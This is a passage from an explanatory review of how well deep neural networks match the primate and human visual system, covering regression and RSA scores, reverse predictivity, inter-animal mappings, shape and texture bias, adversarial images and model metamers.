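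This gives a network unlike the brain a way to score well. By Elmoznino and Bonner's reasoning, high-dimensional networks should generally predict neurons better even if the brain's representation is low-dimensional. They argue that high dimensionality is still a real strength rather than a flaw in the scoring. The networks were tested on images left out of the fit, so simple overfitting can't explain their predictions, and the high-dimensional ones were also better at learning new categories from 50 examples each. But high dimensionality could be useful for vision without making a network more like the brain.

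### What determines the regression error?

Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the network's features also have to line up with the brain's responses. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, separate the two influences mathematically. With $p$ training images, the expected error of ridge regression, as a share of the total neural response, is

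$$E(p) = \sum_i W_i \cdot \frac{c\,\kappa^2}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2}$$

$W_i$ is the share of the neural response that lies along the network's $i$-th principal component, and $\lambda_i$ is again the variance of the network's activity along it. The numbers $c$ and $\kappa$ are the same for every component and depend on the variances, the number of images and the ridge penalty. With no training images, the error is 1. As images are added, the error shrinks quickly along high-variance components and slowly along the others.

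Suppose a network has two components, with $p\lambda$ equal to 9 for the large one and 0.5 for the small one. Suppose also that $\kappa$ is 1 and $c$ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The remaining error is then 1/100, or 0.01, along the large component and 1/2.25, or 0.44, along the small one. If 80 per cent of the neural response lies along the large component, the total error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.10. If 80 per cent lies along the small component, it is 0.36. The effective dimensionality is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how well the network's main directions line up with the neurons'.

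Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks. It predicted the actual errors almost perfectly in V4 and IT and slightly less well in V1 and V2. To find out why a trained ResNet-50 predicts IT better than an untrained one, they put the variances $\lambda_i$ from one network and the overlaps $W_i$ from the other into the formula. The error was low whenever the overlaps came from the trained network, whichever variances they used. Training therefore helped mainly by aligning the network's directions with the neural responses, rather than by changing the variances.

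They also found no strong link between effective dimensionality and error when they used a layer's full activity. The link returned in IT when they averaged each filter's activity over the whole image, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done, but the predictions then generally got worse. Elmoznino and Bonner did find a weaker link without averaging, and warn against comparing effective dimensionality across very different architectures. Variety seems to explain some of the differences between similar convolutional networks, but not why networks in general predict the brain.

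### Do the best-scoring networks have anything else in common?

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, found that the networks with the best regression scores tend to share a way of organising their features. The networks would not need this shared organisation if the scores reflected only the variety of their features.

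A network has to recognise a chair from any angle. It can do this by ignoring the angle, which is called invariance, or by representing the angle in directions of activity that don't interfere with the ones for identity, which is called factorisation. Only factorisation keeps the information about the angle. Lindsey and Issa measure it as

$$\text{factorisation} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance from the angle that falls in the other variables' subspace}}{\text{total variance from the angle}}$$

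The subspace is the set of directions that hold 90 per cent of the variance caused by everything else in the scene. If turning the chair causes a variance of 10 in the activity and 2 of that lies in the subspace, factorisation is 0.8.

In macaque recordings, factorisation of object identity from position and background increased from V4 to IT. To test whether factorisation was useful, the researchers rotated the average responses to each object so that they overlapped more with the variation within each object. This left invariance unchanged, but a classifier became much worse at identifying the objects.

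They then made sets of images, 4,000 in total, in which only one variable changed at a time (lighting, background, viewpoint or object pose), and ran them through a wide range of networks. Networks that factorised these variables more strongly tended to match the brain and behaviour better across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. Invariance to lighting and background was also associated with a better match, but invariance to pose and viewpoint was not. IT therefore seems to keep information about an object's pose that a pose-invariant network discards.

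Factorisation also helped to predict which networks would match the brain best, even after accounting for how well each network classified objects. Effective dimensionality did not improve these predictions for the neural and fMRI data. The results were similar when the researchers used only ResNet-50 networks, or compared distances instead of using regression.

This is good evidence that the scores reflect more than having many features. However, it is a correlation, and Lindsey and Issa suggest training networks to factorise more to test whether this improves the match. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* adds further evidence. Across 162 networks, those with more of the dimensions that recur in other networks predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. If any varied set of features were enough, there would be less reason to expect the shared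 dimensions to go with better predictions.

### How the images can mislead RSA

RSA avoids the flexibility of regression, but two systems that respond to different properties of the images can still agree about which images are alike if those properties happen to vary together in the test set.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this with birds, bicycles, dogs and planes in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Here is a smaller version with invented numbers. Each picture has two measurable features, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph. One system judges how different two pictures are by the distance between their points. The other uses only the angle between the points as seen from the origin. The birds are at (1, 4) and (1, 5) and the bicycle is at (4, 1). The dogs are at (1, 1) and (1, 2) and the plane is at (4,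 5).

| Pair | Difference by distance | Difference by angle |
|---|---|---|
| bird A–bird B | 1.0 | 2.7° |
| bird A–bicycle | 4.2 | 61.9° |
| bird B–bicycle | 5.0 | 64.7° |
| dog A–dog B | 1.0 | 18.4° |
| dog A–plane | 5.0 | 6.3° |
| dog B–plane | 4.2 | 12.1° |

The two systems rank the pairs of pictures in the same order for the birds and the bicycle, so their Spearman correlation is 1. For the dogs and the plane, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1, even though the systems are the same and both sets of pictures contain animals and a vehicle. An experimenter who used only the birds and the bicycle would conclude that the systems had the same representation.

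Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of images a modulation effect. They report that both effects also occur with real neural data, and argue that the usual image sets make them likely because the image categories form a hierarchy. For example, half of the 96 images in Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's study were animate and half were inanimate. Any feature that differs between animals and objects, such as a typical outline or texture, could produce some of the same large divisions in the distances between images.

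Defenders of RSA can answer that it was never meant to identify the features. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a full table of distances captures what information any linear readout could extract, if researchers first correct for the structure of the noise. Two systems with the same distances would then support the same simple decisions about the tested images, whatever features they used. This similarity is real, but it covers only those images. It is also weaker than what most people would mean by having the same representation, which is that both systems respond to the same things in the world.

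Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA leaves open whether a network is what philosophers call a "how-actually" explanation, one that describes how the brain really recognises objects. The network might do the task in a different way from the brain.

### Different scores rank networks differently

Whether one network seems more brain-like than another can also depend on the choice of score. In Leutenegger's comparison, for example, the untrained network scored higher than the trained one at V1 with one version of RSA, but not with regression.

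Even when models are compared by regression, changing only the number of training images can reverse a ranking. With few images, the error depends mostly on high-variance components, and lower-variance ones start to matter as images are added. Canatar and colleagues found that one layer of ResNet18 had the lowest error in IT when the mapping was fitted on few images, and the highest when it was fitted on many.

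Two networks with the same error can also be wrong in different ways. One might miss a single component that accounts for 0.4 of the neural response, while the other misses four components that account for 0.1 each. Both have a total error of 0.4, but a neuroscientist would have to fix different things to improve each model.

Regression and RSA measure different things, so their scores can disagree and still be meaningful. Some choices of method also make little difference. In Canatar and colleagues' tests, ridge regression and Brain-Score's partial least squares ranked the networks similarly when they used the same measure of accuracy. But a result that holds with only one kind of score is weak evidence for a general claim about which network is closest to the brain.

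### Is the whole argument a fallacy?

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the form of the reasoning. Researchers often argue like this:

1. If a network works like the brain, it will predict brain activity.
2. This network predicts brain activity.
3. Therefore, this network works like the brain.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone might have washed the street.

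The usual reply is that science rarely proves anything by deduction. A wet street makes rain more likely, by an amount that depends on how often streets get wet for other reasons. Similarly, a high score can favour a shared representation without proving it. Treating any experiment that confirms a theory's predictions as proof of the theory would be the same fallacy, so the charge of fallacy can't by itself show that the evidence from networks is unusually bad.

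This reply is correct, but it doesn't fully justify the argument. Weighing explanations by likelihood requires some estimate of how often networks unlike the brain score high, and papers that report scores only for the researchers' preferred networks don't provide one. The charge also applies in full to anyone who infers directly from a high score that the brain works like the network. Khosla and Wehbe, for example, are more careful. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, they use prediction accuracy only to check that their models are adequate, then study the models' selectivity with other methods.

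### Which claims lose their support?

The likelihood ratio depends on the claim, because different claims have different alternatives. If the claim is that IT uses recurrent connections, the alternative is a feedforward system, and very deep feedforward networks can predict IT about as well as recurrent ones. The ratio is then close to 1, so the score provides almost no evidence. The delay in IT's responses to difficult images is still evidence for recurrence, because it doesn't depend on which network scores best. Scores alone are similarly weak evidence that the brain uses convolution or attention.

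Small differences between leading networks are also almost no evidence of which one is more like the brain. A lead of 0.01 in IT, for example, is smaller than the standard deviation across 15 quite different networks, which is 0.016.

The objections weaken, but don't eliminate, the evidence that networks share some features with the visual cortex. A varied set of features can raise a score without any special resemblance, and the choice of images can make RSA misleading. But neither problem explains why training aligns a network's main directions with IT's responses, or why networks that keep pose and viewpoint in separate subspaces tend to match better. A single high score therefore has a likelihood ratio above 1, though probably much closer to 1.5 than to 9.

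This problem hardly affects the weak claim, that training helps a network predict neural responses. Tests of that claim compare a trained network with an untrained copy using the same kind of mapping, so a flexible mapping helps both.

The problem is much worse for the strong claim, because it requires the whole representation to match. A network with some of the brain's features, in the wrong proportions and mixed with many others, could get the same regression score as a network with the brain's representation. To tell them apart, researchers need tests that the first network would usually fail.

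## Do the matches survive stricter tests?

Using a second monkey as the standard is stricter than requiring a high regression score. Two macaques recognise the same objects with the same areas of cortex, so a network that shares their representation should relate to one monkey's IT in the same way that the other monkey's IT does.

### How alike are two monkeys?

Kar (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, compared how IT neurons in eight macaques responded to 640 images. Some neurons had a nearly identical counterpart in another animal, but not all did. Regression predicting one monkey's responses from another's explained about 60 per cent of the variance, even after Kar corrected for the limited number of recorded neurons. By this estimate, a network exactly like one monkey would still leave about 40 per cent of the variance in another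 monkey's responses unexplained.

A network that explains half of the variance in IT is therefore closer to the best realistic score than the noise ceiling suggests. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) estimate that networks predict the Majaj and Hong recordings about 90 per cent as well as animals predict each other. They give a similar figure for human fMRI with natural images. But in the macaque's dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best networks predict neural activity far less well than other animals do. Feather and colleagues conclude that the standard object recognition benchmarks leave little room for improvement, and that researchers should build new ones instead of pursuing small gains.

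They also want to formally require the comparison between individuals. The NeuroAI Turing Test applies the idea of Alan Turing's 1950 test, which checks whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a person's, to a network's internal activity. The researcher chooses a measure of distance between representations and applies it to every pair of animals, then to the network and each animal. The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the network's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole animal would also have to pass on behaviour.

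The statistical part has little power when there are few animals. Many macaque studies use two, which gives at most two distances between animals (one in each direction) and two between the network and the animals. A rank test comparing two numbers with two others can't produce a two-sided p-value below 1/3, so it couldn't reject even a terrible network. The conclusion would then depend on whether the network's distances looked larger than those between animals.

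Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on the chosen measure. If researchers use ordinary regression to predict brain responses from a network's features, the network could pass even if it has thousands of features that no monkey brain has.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Running the regression in reverse, from the brain area to the network, reveals those extra features. Suppose a brain area represents two independent features of an image, outline and texture, and a network has equal numbers of units for outline, texture, exact colour and exact position. The network predicts the brain area perfectly. The brain area predicts the outline and texture units perfectly but the colour and position units not at all, so its average score across the network's units is 50 per cent.

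The formula is the usual one with the two sides exchanged. For unit $j$ of the network and image $x$,

$$\hat{z}_j(x) = v_j \cdot y(x) + c_j$$

where $y(x)$ now lists the responses of all the recorded sites, and the researcher fits separate weights $v_j$ and a constant $c_j$ for each unit. The average share of variance explained on held-out images, corrected for noise, is the network's reverse predictivity.

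*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduced this measure and was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. The 1,320 images showed ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. Muzellec and Kar's earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques. The monkeys had to tell the objects apart in 45 tasks, one for each pair.

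Networks that explained about 50 per cent of the variance in IT often contained many units that IT could not predict. Between monkeys, the regression worked about equally well in both directions. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) reports that the recorded IT sites explained only 12 per cent of the variance in the average unit of a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method.

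Some of this gap could come from the recordings. Electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT, so a network unit may seem unlike any neuron in the brain only because nobody recorded the neurons that resemble it. Muzellec and Kar argue that the symmetry between monkeys confirms the mismatch is real. Symmetry alone is weak support, because two equally sparse samples should predict each other about equally well whatever they miss. Stronger support comes from the fact that the same kind of sample predicts another monkey's neurons better than it predicts many network units. Sparse sampling could explain this difference only if the missing neurons mattered more for predicting the network than for predicting the other monkey, which could happen if the electrodes sat in similar parts of IT in both animals and missed the same kinds of neuron. Thobani and colleagues, who also use two-way regression,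 list the effect of sparse sampling as a question for future work.

### The units that the brain can predict

Muzellec and Kar call units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts badly "unique". Eighty people had judged the same images, with a reliability of 0.89 for individual images. In the conference abstract, the best-predicted tenth of units was better than the worst-predicted tenth at predicting how accurately both people and monkeys told the objects apart. This held across object categories. The IT neurons that other monkeys' neurons predicted best also predicted human behaviour better.

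The common units also predict human mistakes, which would be unlikely if they matched IT by accident. This makes it harder to dismiss the match as a by-product of regression. However, any unit that carries clear information about object identity will tend to correlate with both IT and behaviour, so the result doesn't show that networks and brains compute this information in the same way.

Reverse predictivity depends on how many dimensions a network's features have, its training objective and how well the network resists tiny image changes designed to cause errors. Dodaro (2026, *CIAN Seminars*), in a newsletter report of a talk by Muzellec, writes that larger capacity and optimisation for a single task improved forward predictivity but reduced reverse predictivity, while training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both. Kostousov and colleagues report that the gap between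 the two directions is especially large in contrastive networks. These networks had predicted the brain as well as supervised ones, so the objective may matter more than those scores suggested.

How well networks match IT also depends on what the monkeys are doing. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques that either just looked at the 1,320 images or had to identify the objects. The 38 networks, trained for object recognition, predicted IT slightly worse during the task, although the team had expected a better match. The drop was largest in late responses, 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, when recurrent processing has had time to act. Reverse predictivity did not differ significantly. Most benchmarks use recordings from monkeys that only look, so they may miss this difference.

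### Training a network to be easier to predict

Kostousov and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing how a network spreads its activity over its principal components. In many networks, the share of variance along the $i$-th component falls roughly as

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α describes how quickly variance falls from one component to the next. When α is 0.5, the tenth component has about 32 per cent as much variance as the first. When α is 1.5, it has only 3 per cent, so a few components dominate. Earlier work had found an α of about 1 in visual cortex. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR on a subset of ImageNet, without neural data, and penalised any difference between one layer's α and a chosen target. They then used 3,200 images to compare this layer with 168 IT sites.

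Reverse predictivity rose from 12 to 29 per cent in the networks with the steepest spectra. To score both directions together, the researchers used the harmonic mean of forward predictivity $F$ and reverse predictivity $R$:

$$\text{two-way predictivity} = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

The combined score rose from about 20 to 31 per cent, a relative improvement of 55 per cent. The paper calls the loss in forward predictivity modest. But a combined score of 20 with $R$ at 12 implies that $F$ was about 60, and a score of 31 with $R$ at 29 implies that it fell to about 33. The network would then have lost nearly half of its ability to predict IT, although rounding means that $F$ could have started as low as 44. If it started at 60, the ordinary average of the two directions fell from 36 to 31, so whether the network improved overall depends on how heavily the score penalises a gap between the directions.

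Reverse predictivity also rose for a simple reason. The penalty reduced the network's effective dimensionality, which left fewer independent features to predict from brain responses. In the extreme, a network whose units all copied a single IT neuron would have perfect reverse predictivity but be useless as a model of IT. The largest gains came with exponents between 1.2 and 1.6, above the value for visual cortex, so they didn't come from matching the brain's spectrum. Training can change the asymmetry, but in this experiment it mostly removed features that IT lacks and did not add ones that IT has.

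### Letting animals set the rules for the mapping

Researchers have long disagreed about how flexible the mapping between a network and the brain should be. Linear regression may hide real differences between the two. Pairing each unit with a single neuron avoids that problem but may miss real similarities. Thobani and colleagues propose using the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, which they call the inter-animal transform class. Networks are then compared with the brain using the same kind of mapping, which has to work in both directions, as it does between animals.

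They started with a simulated population of copies of a contrastively trained AlexNet, with different starting weights and training image orders. Even between these copies, linear regression predicted the middle layers only moderately well. The cause was the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its output, here softplus, $\log(1 + e^u)$, a smooth version of a threshold at zero. The summed inputs were almost linearly related between copies, but the outputs were not.

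For example, suppose two units in one copy have inputs of −1 and 2, so their outputs are 0.31 and 2.13. A unit in the other copy receives the sum of those inputs, 1, so its output is 1.31. Adding the two outputs gives 2.44 instead. Undoing the softplus first recovers −1 and 2, which add up to 1, and reapplying softplus gives the correct 1.31. A regression on the outputs could choose weights that fit this image, but the same weights would fail on others. A mapping that undoes softplus, fits linear weights and reapplies softplus predicted the copies much better than plain regression. An approximate version also did better on recordings from 31 mice. It did not do better on human fMRI, perhaps because a voxel averages over too many neurons for the effect to show.

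To check whether a mapping could still tell different things apart, Thobani and colleagues used the silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average dissimilarity between the same area in different individuals, and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.6, the score is 0.67. With a very strict mapping, everything might look dissimilar, so that $a$ is 0.7, $b$ is 0.8 and the score is only 0.13. This is roughly what happened with soft matching, a method that pairs individual units. It predicted responses less accurately than regression, and it also separated areas less well because the same area looked too different from one individual to another. A very flexible mapping, a seven-layer network, separated the layers of the simulated animals less well than the softplus mapping did. In humans, ridge regression was best at both predicting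 responses and separating areas.

A mapping can therefore predict accurately and still be specific. This partly answers the complaint that linear regression is too flexible, because much of the problem seems to come from running it in only one direction. In human higher visual areas, two-way ridge regression separated two convolutional networks and two transformers more clearly than soft matching did, and it did the same for topographic networks. But a wider spread of scores doesn't guarantee that the most brain-like network scores highest. The silhouette test measured how well the mappings separate areas of real brains or layers of known networks, which is easier than telling a brain from a network that closely imitates it. The simulated animals were also more alike than real ones are likely to be.

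### Checking relations between areas

Another way to catch an imitation is to compare a network layer with the whole visual system at once. Activity in one person's V4 predicts another person's V4 well, some neighbouring areas fairly well and distant areas poorly. *Only Brains Align with Brains* calls this list of scores an alignment pattern and proposes that any layer that stands for V4 should reproduce it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

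| Source of the prediction | Score for V1 | Score for V4 | Score for motion area MT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 of another person | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Layer of network A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Layer of network B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Both layers score 0.6 for V4, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But network B's layer is related to motion processing in a way that V4 isn't.

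The study compared 47 networks with fMRI data from ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second videos. By ordinary scores, V-JEPA 2 did best overall, closely followed by very different networks, including CLIP and a transformer trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene. The researchers repeatedly resampled the ten people and counted a network as tied with the best one if its average fell within the best network's 95 per cent confidence interval. In most brain areas, several networks tied with the best one.

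The cross-region patterns were highly stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks that had tied on the ordinary scores differed sharply on this test. These failures count against treating a network's layers as stand-ins for particular brain areas. It's less clear that each failure reflects a difference in what the area itself computes. People watching a video move their eyes and attend to the same events, which could create similar relations between areas in every viewer. A network that processes each frame in full has no eye movements or attention shifts to relate its layers in this way.

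### Which dimensions of the response does a network recover?

Two networks can also reach the same score for one area by predicting different parts of its response. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to see the difference in fMRI from eight people who viewed the same 515 photographs several times. They split the repeats into halves and found the directions of activity, or patterns across voxels, that one half could reliably predict in the other. They then measured how much of each direction a network or another person's brain could recover:

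$$\text{coverage} = \lVert Q^{\top} u \rVert^2$$

The vector $u$ has length 1 and points along one of the reliable directions. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the predicted responses. In an area with just two voxels, if $u$ is (1, 0) and all predictions lie along (0.8, 0.6), the coverage is 0.8², or 0.64. Coverage of 1 means the predictions can vary fully along $u$, and 0 means they can't vary along it at all.

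A direction's weight reflects how consistently it could be predicted, and on average the first three directions carried 88.6 per cent of the total weight. Other people's brains covered 96 per cent of the leading direction and 87 per cent of the first ten together, so brains share the most reliable directions almost completely and the others somewhat less.

Nakamura and colleagues also compared trained and untrained versions of four architectures. In some cases the two versions predicted brain responses about equally accurately but recovered different dimensions. So even when an untrained network scores nearly as high as a trained one, training may still have changed something important. The analysis covered only areas V1 to V4, so it doesn't show whether the same thing happens in IT.

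### Testing networks on images chosen to expose them

Altered images can reveal differences between networks and the brain that ordinary photographs do not. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes photographs for which a mapping from CLIP's ResNet-50 predicts a strong response in a human brain area selective for faces, places or bodies. The mapping predicts responses to the original photographs well, but a change too small for a person to see can make the predicted response collapse. It would be very surprising if the brain area reacted the same way. Networks trained to resist such changes have smoother predictions, and the study finds their sensitivities more brain-like.

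The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading networks predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons equally well, but differed when researchers used the networks to synthesise images for controlling the neurons' firing precisely. A review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, described in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), recommends choosing images on which rival networks make different predictions.

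### What part do networks and brains share?

A network that fails these tests can still have much in common with the brain. Monkeys' brains also differ from each other, and a network can have most of IT's features along with many that IT lacks. The question is then how large the shared set of features is and what it contains.

Networks can reproduce nearly as much of IT's response as another monkey can, at least for the usual images and with linear regression, but much of what the networks represent is missing from the recorded activity in IT. This would be expected if networks contain most of IT's stimulus features along with many that are useful only for their own training tasks. For instance, a network trained on ImageNet has to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog.

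The shared part seems to be mainly information about what objects are. The units that IT predicts best also best predict how people and monkeys judge objects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* found that the dimensions that recur across networks capture high-level, conceptual properties of objects. These dimensions are associated with better predictions of IT, and they appear across different architectures, objectives and training sets, so no single design choice can account for them.

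This overlap appears more in combinations of units than in individual ones. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* found that network units selective for faces, bodies or places lack the stable response profiles of the corresponding human areas. Those units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting those areas' responses, although weighted combinations of a network's features predict them well. A unit's preference for faces therefore doesn't make it a counterpart of the brain's face area.

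These results fit a limited version of the strong claim, that training on varied images leads different systems to some of the same object features, but they count against the full version, that their whole representations converge. Muzellec found that larger networks predict the brain better while the brain predicts them worse. If this finding holds, scale may even make full convergence less likely.

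## Do the networks recognise objects the way people do?

If a network and the brain represent objects the same way, both should have trouble with the same pictures and be affected by the same illusions. Behavioural scores keep improving with scale, even where the match to IT levels off or falls. But these scores are averages over many pictures. Psychologists often design pictures to test which features people rely on, and networks that predict IT well often fail to match people's responses to these pictures.

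### Do they make the same mistakes?

Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time will agree on most pictures even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{chance}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies alone. For the two observers, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they agree on 73.4 per cent of the pictures, kappa is 0.054 / 0.32 = 0.17.

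*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which found that kappa between people and a range of networks was close to zero, even for CORnet-S, which had one of the highest behavioural scores on Brain-Score. Networks trained on far more images, such as CLIP, later came closer to people. But for photographs reduced to their edges, the ten networks at the top of Brain-Score still reached a kappa of only 0.17.

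### Experiments from the psychology of vision

Bowers and colleagues object that the usual benchmarks can't show which properties of a picture a network used. The pictures differ in shape, colour, texture and size all at once, and the network gets a single score. A controlled experiment changes one property and measures the effect. Brain-Score includes data from 17 conditions in which Geirhos and colleagues altered photographs in different ways, but it averages over them, which hides the effect of each alteration.

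In one example, Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to pictures from the Majaj and Hong dataset. The patch's position indicated the category, and a network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the patch instead of the object. When the researchers placed the patches so that categories far apart in IT also had patches far apart, the network's RSA score with macaque IT was about as high as that of a network pretrained on ImageNet. A high score therefore doesn't rule out that a network relies on something other than the object. But the researchers chose the patch positions to produce this match, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks score well for this reason.

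People recognise a silhouette mainly by its overall outline. Giving a camel's silhouette a jagged edge destroys the small curves but keeps the overall shape, while cutting it up and rearranging the pieces keeps the small curves but destroys the overall shape. Nicholas Baker and colleagues found in 2018 that networks recognised the rearranged silhouettes better than the jagged ones, while people did the reverse.

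People also pay attention to how the parts of an object are related. In experiments from 1996, participants learned to identify objects made of a few connected lines. The experimenters then moved one line so that it joined its neighbour from below instead of from above, and participants rarely mistook this version for the original. When the experimenters moved two lines but kept all such relations the same, participants often mistook the result for the original, even though more pixels had changed. Networks classified both versions as the original, even after training on relations of this kind.

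Another example is uncrowding. People can easily tell whether the upper of two short vertical lines is shifted to the left or right of the lower one. Drawing a square around the lines makes this much harder. Adding a row of further squares makes it easier again, probably because people group the squares together and see the lines as separate. Standard networks don't explain this effect, but LAMINART, a model that psychologists built to explain grouping, partly does.

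Networks also struggled to judge whether two shapes are the same. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers trained networks on several sets of simple drawings and tested them on sets left out of training, and the networks failed on some of those.

Nothing in ImageNet training requires a network to compare two shapes or judge the offset of two lines, so failing at these tasks is not very surprising. The results on silhouettes and on the relations between parts count more against the networks, because they concern object recognition itself.

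Bowers and colleagues conclude that networks explain almost no findings from psychology, and that researchers should stop ranking the networks by how well they predict benchmark data.

### Texture or shape?

The best-known of these experiments tests whether people and networks rely more on shape or on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so about 22 per cent of the time.

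The training pictures caused much of this bias. In ordinary photographs, texture is often enough to identify the category. The researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The same architecture, trained on the repainted pictures, chose shape about 81 per cent of the time. Some larger networks have since shown a stronger preference for shape without such training. In 2023, Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, chose shape 87 per cent of the time. A strong texture bias therefore depends on the network and its training set, and is no longer a general difference between networks and people.

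But a network that prefers shape in these pictures may not use shape as people do. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues (2022) invented objects that could be identified either by their shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People learned the shapes but couldn't learn some of the other features at all. Networks relied on the other features. Even a ResNet-50 that had first been trained to prefer shape did so after the researchers froze all but its last layer. The frozen layers must still have represented the other features, or the last layer could not have used them. This fits the finding from reverse predictivity that networks contain many features that IT seems to lack.

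Networks that rely on texture might at least represent textures as people do. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested this with 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped, bumpy and woven. For each photograph and layer, they calculated a table called the Gram matrix:

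$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im} F_{jm}$$

$F_{im}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $m$. An entry of the Gram matrix is large when two filters respond strongly at the same positions, wherever in the picture those positions are. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur, so it roughly captures a picture's texture without the arrangement that makes up its objects. Style transfer uses the same matrix.

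A clustering program then sorted the photographs into 47 groups by their Gram matrices. Groups that matched people's classes perfectly would have provided log₂ 47, or about 5.55 bits, of information about a photograph's class. The best network reached about 2.7 bits. Networks that did better did not have higher Brain-Scores (the correlation was −0.13 with the overall score and −0.17 with the neural score). With only 12 networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so de Paolis and colleagues could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, their data provide no evidence that a network with a higher Brain-Score is a better model of how people see textures.

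### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is designed to make a network fail. The usual method resembles the one for driving neurons in V4. A program follows the gradient that raises the score of a wrong label, but keeps every pixel very close to its original value, so the picture looks unchanged to a person.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose a network's preference for "chair" over "boat" is a weighted sum of the values in the image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the program shifts every value by 1/255 of the full range in the direction that favours "boat", the sum falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9. Odds of 100 to 1 in favour of "chair" correspond to a sum of 4.6, so after the change the network prefers "boat" by almost 4 to 1. Deep networks are more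 complicated, but small changes can add up in them in a similar way.

Another kind of adversarial image looks like noise or an abstract pattern to people, but a network assigns it to a familiar category with over 99 per cent confidence. Some researchers have compared these errors to human illusions, but Bowers and colleagues reply that the two are nothing alike. A 2019 study reported that people and networks interpret such pictures similarly, but careful behavioural tests by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers in 2020 did not support this.

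The brain's responses may be less stable than people's perception suggests. In 2022, Chong Guo and colleagues used the same kind of attack on neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. Individual neurons were about as sensitive to tiny changes as the units of networks trained to resist them. If this is right, ordinary networks still differ from the visual cortex in their sensitivity to such changes, but networks trained for robustness may not differ much.

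### Images that a network can't tell apart

Networks can also fail to detect differences that are obvious to people. *MAME* defines metamers as physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to produce a yellow that people can't distinguish from pure yellow light. If a network unit adds the values of two pixels, the pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) are metamers for it, because both sum to 1.

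Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for whole layers. They ran a natural image through a network and recorded the activity in one layer. They then adjusted the pixels of a noise image until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer. The later layers depend only on this activity, so the network gives both images the same label.

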